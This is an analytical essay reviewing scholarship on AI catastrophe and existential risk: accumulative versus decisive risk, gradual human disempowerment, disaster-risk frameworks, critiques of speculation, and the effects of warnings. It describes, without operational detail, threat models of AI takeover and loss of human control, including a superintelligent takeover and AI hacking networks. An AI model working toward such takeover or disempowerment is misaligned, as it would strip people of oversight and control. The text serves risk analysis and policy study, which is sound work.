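Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that gradual harms could also be existential. She calls a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, a "decisive" risk. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

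She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake material is so common that public debate has nearly broken down, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A warning system built for sudden events might detect the attack on the grids, but it would have missed the years in which society lost its ability to cope.

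The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a similar danger on a smaller scale. As Chin explains, small failures in a complex system with tightly linked parts can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, even if each part seems to work as intended. Evaluators who test one AI model at a time would miss this kind of problem.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so we can infer little from it about whether a collapse would be permanent. Her argument is stronger for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and she allows for this weaker reading.

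Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks their complexity is a reason to monitor them. She wants separate bodies to watch each sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI. But she leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie and which signs would show that one was near.

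### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific gradual danger. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less, and threats to strike or to stop paying taxes will matter less. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps slower human staff could lose to one that doesn't. These losses of influence can reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers lobby for laws that suit them. People could end up unable to regain their influence.

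Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Some of their governments need little tax from citizens and also give them little say. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore be able to protect citizens' say in government, if people build them before they lose their bargaining power.

Chin includes gradual loss of control among six catastrophic AI risks, but notes that frontier companies typically test their models for only three of the six: help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and sudden loss of control. This gives some support to Kuhlemann's complaint. The indicators below are untested suggestions for filling the gap.

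| Concern | Possible indicator | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unsexy risks that creep | Share of important decisions that people make, compared with a fixed year | People may approve decisions without reading them |
| Accumulating damage | Time that payments, power and hospitals take to recover from ordinary failures | Recovery may slow because of staff cuts unrelated to AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Share of tax revenue that comes from human work; how often officials overrule AI advice | Tax law may change; the advice may have improved |

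Recovery time is a promising warning sign because some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a breakdown. If a payments network clears half of its backlog every hour, an eighth is left after three hours. If it clears only a fifth every hour, about half is left. An official could notice that difference long before the network failed completely, though not every breakdown follows such a slowdown.

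The figures on how often officials overrule AI advice need a further check. If officials reject 8% of an AI system's recommendations one year and 1% five years later, either the system has improved or the officials have stopped checking. Their agency could find out which by adding some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officials reject.

Defenders of the catastrophic framing can fairly say that it has not ignored slow harms. Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, and the experts in the MIT study put power centralisation among their five most severe risks. Slow harms also leave more time for elections, courts and ordinary lawmaking to correct them, which is a reason to spend more of the emergency budget on sudden ones. That reason does not hold if the slow harm is that people lose the power to make corrections.

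### The five parts of a disaster

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that existential risk researchers mostly study lists of hazards, such as AI, engineered pandemics and asteroids. (Cremer also co-wrote *Artificial Canaries*.) Disaster researchers instead study how a hazard interacts with the society it strikes. Cooke's post describes a five-part version of this approach: hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and response.

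Suppose a country has 10 million bank customers, and 8 million of them use banks that rely on the same AI system to detect fraud. A faulty update makes the system block honest payments. The fault is the hazard, and the 8 million customers are exposed to it. A quarter of them, 2 million people, are vulnerable because they have no cash or second account. Branch staff have the capacity to give emergency cash to 500,000 people a day, so 1.5 million cannot buy food on the first day.

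Suppose half of those 8 million customers belong to banks that use a different system. The same fault then exposes 4 million people, of whom 1 million are vulnerable, and 500,000 go without money. Halving the exposure cuts the harm by two-thirds, although the AI is no safer.

The response can also make things worse, which Cremer and Kemp call "response risk". For example, if the government panics and orders every bank to stop electronic payments, all 10 million customers are exposed, and 2 million go without.

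A capability test measures only the hazard. A regulator could count how many banks share a system today, without forecasting anything, and track the number as more adopt it. This risk model is less helpful for a superintelligent system that could harm people in many ways. Everyone would be exposed and few defences might work, so reducing the hazard would matter most.

### Whose idea of catastrophe

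Cremer and Kemp's main objection is about values. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. It combines three beliefs:

- technology should let people become something better than human (transhumanism);
- the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it (total utilitarianism);
- the effects of our choices on the far future often matter more than their effects today (strong longtermism).

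These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. They think few people would call that a catastrophe. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

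These beliefs can also affect policy. Someone who thinks humanity must develop advanced technology will probably prefer research on safer AI to a ban on building it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to take bans and pauses more seriously, so their criticism doesn't imply that AI is harmless.

People don't have to be transhumanists to worry that AI could kill a great many people. Recent forecasts also tend to count deaths rather than lost potential. This is close to Cremer and Kemp's first proposal, which is to study what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of why it would be bad. Cremer and Kemp also ask researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, borrow better methods from climate and disaster research, bring in people with different views, and let citizens judge the recommendations.

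The field has made less progress on the last of these, as the shortage of African and Latin American experts in the MIT study suggests.

### What citizens could decide

Cremer and Kemp argue that a more diverse group would make better judgements as well as fairer ones. They cite theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can outperform a group of individually better problem-solvers. Averaging shows one way this can happen. If the right answer is 10 and four specialists with the same training all say 14, both their individual answers and their average are wrong by 4. If four people from different backgrounds say 2, 8, 14 and 20, they are wrong by 6 on average, but the average of their answers is 11. This works only if their mistakes differ, so diversity of background may not help if everyone got their idea of AI from the same films.

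The case for public participation is strongest where a choice depends on values. In the earlier example of a test for dangerous models, lowering the alarm level was worthwhile if a miss did more than about 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. Engineers can estimate how many misses and false alarms each level would produce, but they have no special authority to say how much worse a miss is. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could hear from specialists over several weekends, then decide that ratio and which harms to track.

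Cremer and Kemp point to citizens' assemblies on climate change, which have recommended widespread changes in policy. Those assemblies could rely on well-established science, but an assembly on AI would hear from experts who disagree widely about the size of the risk. Assemblies are also slow, so they are better suited to choosing indicators than to deciding what to do about a new alert.

Public oversight could also limit what governments do in the name of safety. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, with its broad surveillance and detention powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with cameras and microphones to guard against inventions that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size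 of the disaster. This doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, because governments with poor emergency services may rely more on such powers, but the finding is still a good reason to give any emergency power over AI an expiry date.

### How much is speculation

Some critics think the warnings lack a sound basis. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit, they had 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

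Many of the papers compared AI with people and treated success at games or benchmarks as a sign of general ability. Many also brought in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without showing how a machine could acquire them. Papers commonly calculated probabilities and dates, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look precise. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, money, political conditions and the power of large technology companies.

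Bareis and colleagues want researchers and officials to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions it would require. An official who followed this advice would ask who owns the data centres, which public services depend on them and who could switch them off. These are good questions even for someone who fears extinction, because the answers show where people could intervene.

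The review is a fair warning about part of the literature, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The reviewers searched the literature before the capability tests and break-ins of 2025 and 2026, and they note that their databases don't cover every view in the field. They mostly describe their findings in terms of "many" or "few" papers, without giving counts. Their criticism of claims about consciousness doesn't apply to AISI's hacking tests, since a model doesn't need to be conscious to take over a network. Some later work, such as the second International AI Safety Report, also deals with material limits.

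*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) goes further and connects speculation about AI with science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. It is reasonable to ask who gains from a warning, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful. But a company can profit from a true warning as well as a false one, so its motive doesn't show whether the warning is true.

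### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts how a 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The concern is well founded because money and political attention are limited. A parliamentary committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence has none left for biased hiring software.

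*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested for this distraction. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of AI.

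| What people rated | Scale | Earlier result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (first experiment) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (second), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (second), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

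The correction accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% standard by chance.

The only result that fits the distraction theory is a 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, and it did not recur in the larger third one. People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms.

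Hoes and Gilardi's study is weak evidence about institutions because it measured opinions after one short exposure, not the effects of years of news coverage. It also didn't follow research grants, committee hours or bills, where giving more to one problem can leave less for another. The EU's AI Act shows how hard such effects are to trace. The EU postponed the Act's rules for hiring software partly because the technical standards were not ready, but the delay looks like distraction because the rules for general-purpose models went ahead.

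Warnings of extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. A campaign can follow that advice without changing its view of the largest risk. But if it talks only about jobs, it may build support for retraining workers but not for testing frontier models.

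### When a forecast changes the future

A forecast about AI can affect the people who build it. Moore's law is the best-known example of this effect in computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. From the early 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps that set out what manufacturers and their suppliers would need to achieve, and by when, to stay on the trend. The prediction had become a target, because a company that believed its rivals would meet the schedule had to invest enough to meet it too.

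Nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without Moore's law as a target, because there is no chip industry that worked without it to compare. Setting a target also doesn't remove physical limits. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who uses the slowing of Moore's law to argue against expecting an intelligence explosion.

A forecast that changes behaviour is also hard to get right. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 10% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that cut the risk by half a point. If f is the published forecast, the real risk is 10 − 0.5f. A forecaster who publishes 10% will bring the risk down to 5% and seem to have exaggerated. A forecast of about 6.7% would match the resulting risk. If warnings instead make companies race, and each point adds half a point of risk,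 publishing 10% raises the risk to 15%, and only a forecast of 20% would match the resulting risk.

Warnings about a dangerous technology have sometimes sped up its development and sometimes led to restraint. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb project, although Germany never came close to building one. In 1974 biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments after colleagues warned of the dangers, and resumed them under safety rules. Cremer and Kemp add that a 1976 treaty against weather warfare seems to have curtailed research into it. But countries can give up a weapon of doubtful value more easily than one that might win a war.

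There is more evidence that warnings about AI have added competitors than that they have slowed anyone down. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the next year. Former OpenAI staff who worried about safety then founded Anthropic. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The leading companies carried on, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. Other people might have built equally capable systems anyway, so these cases don't prove that the warnings sped up the race. Pauses did happen in 2026, but they followed break-ins rather than forecasts.

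How officials respond to a warning about advanced AI probably depends on which danger it describes. A warning that AI will give a rival country a decisive advantage gives them a reason to speed up development, while a warning that developers may lose control of AI gives them a reason to slow down or seek an agreement with the rival. Many warnings contain both messages. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read different versions and ask how they would divide a budget between building AI and making it safer, though officials might choose differently in a real race.
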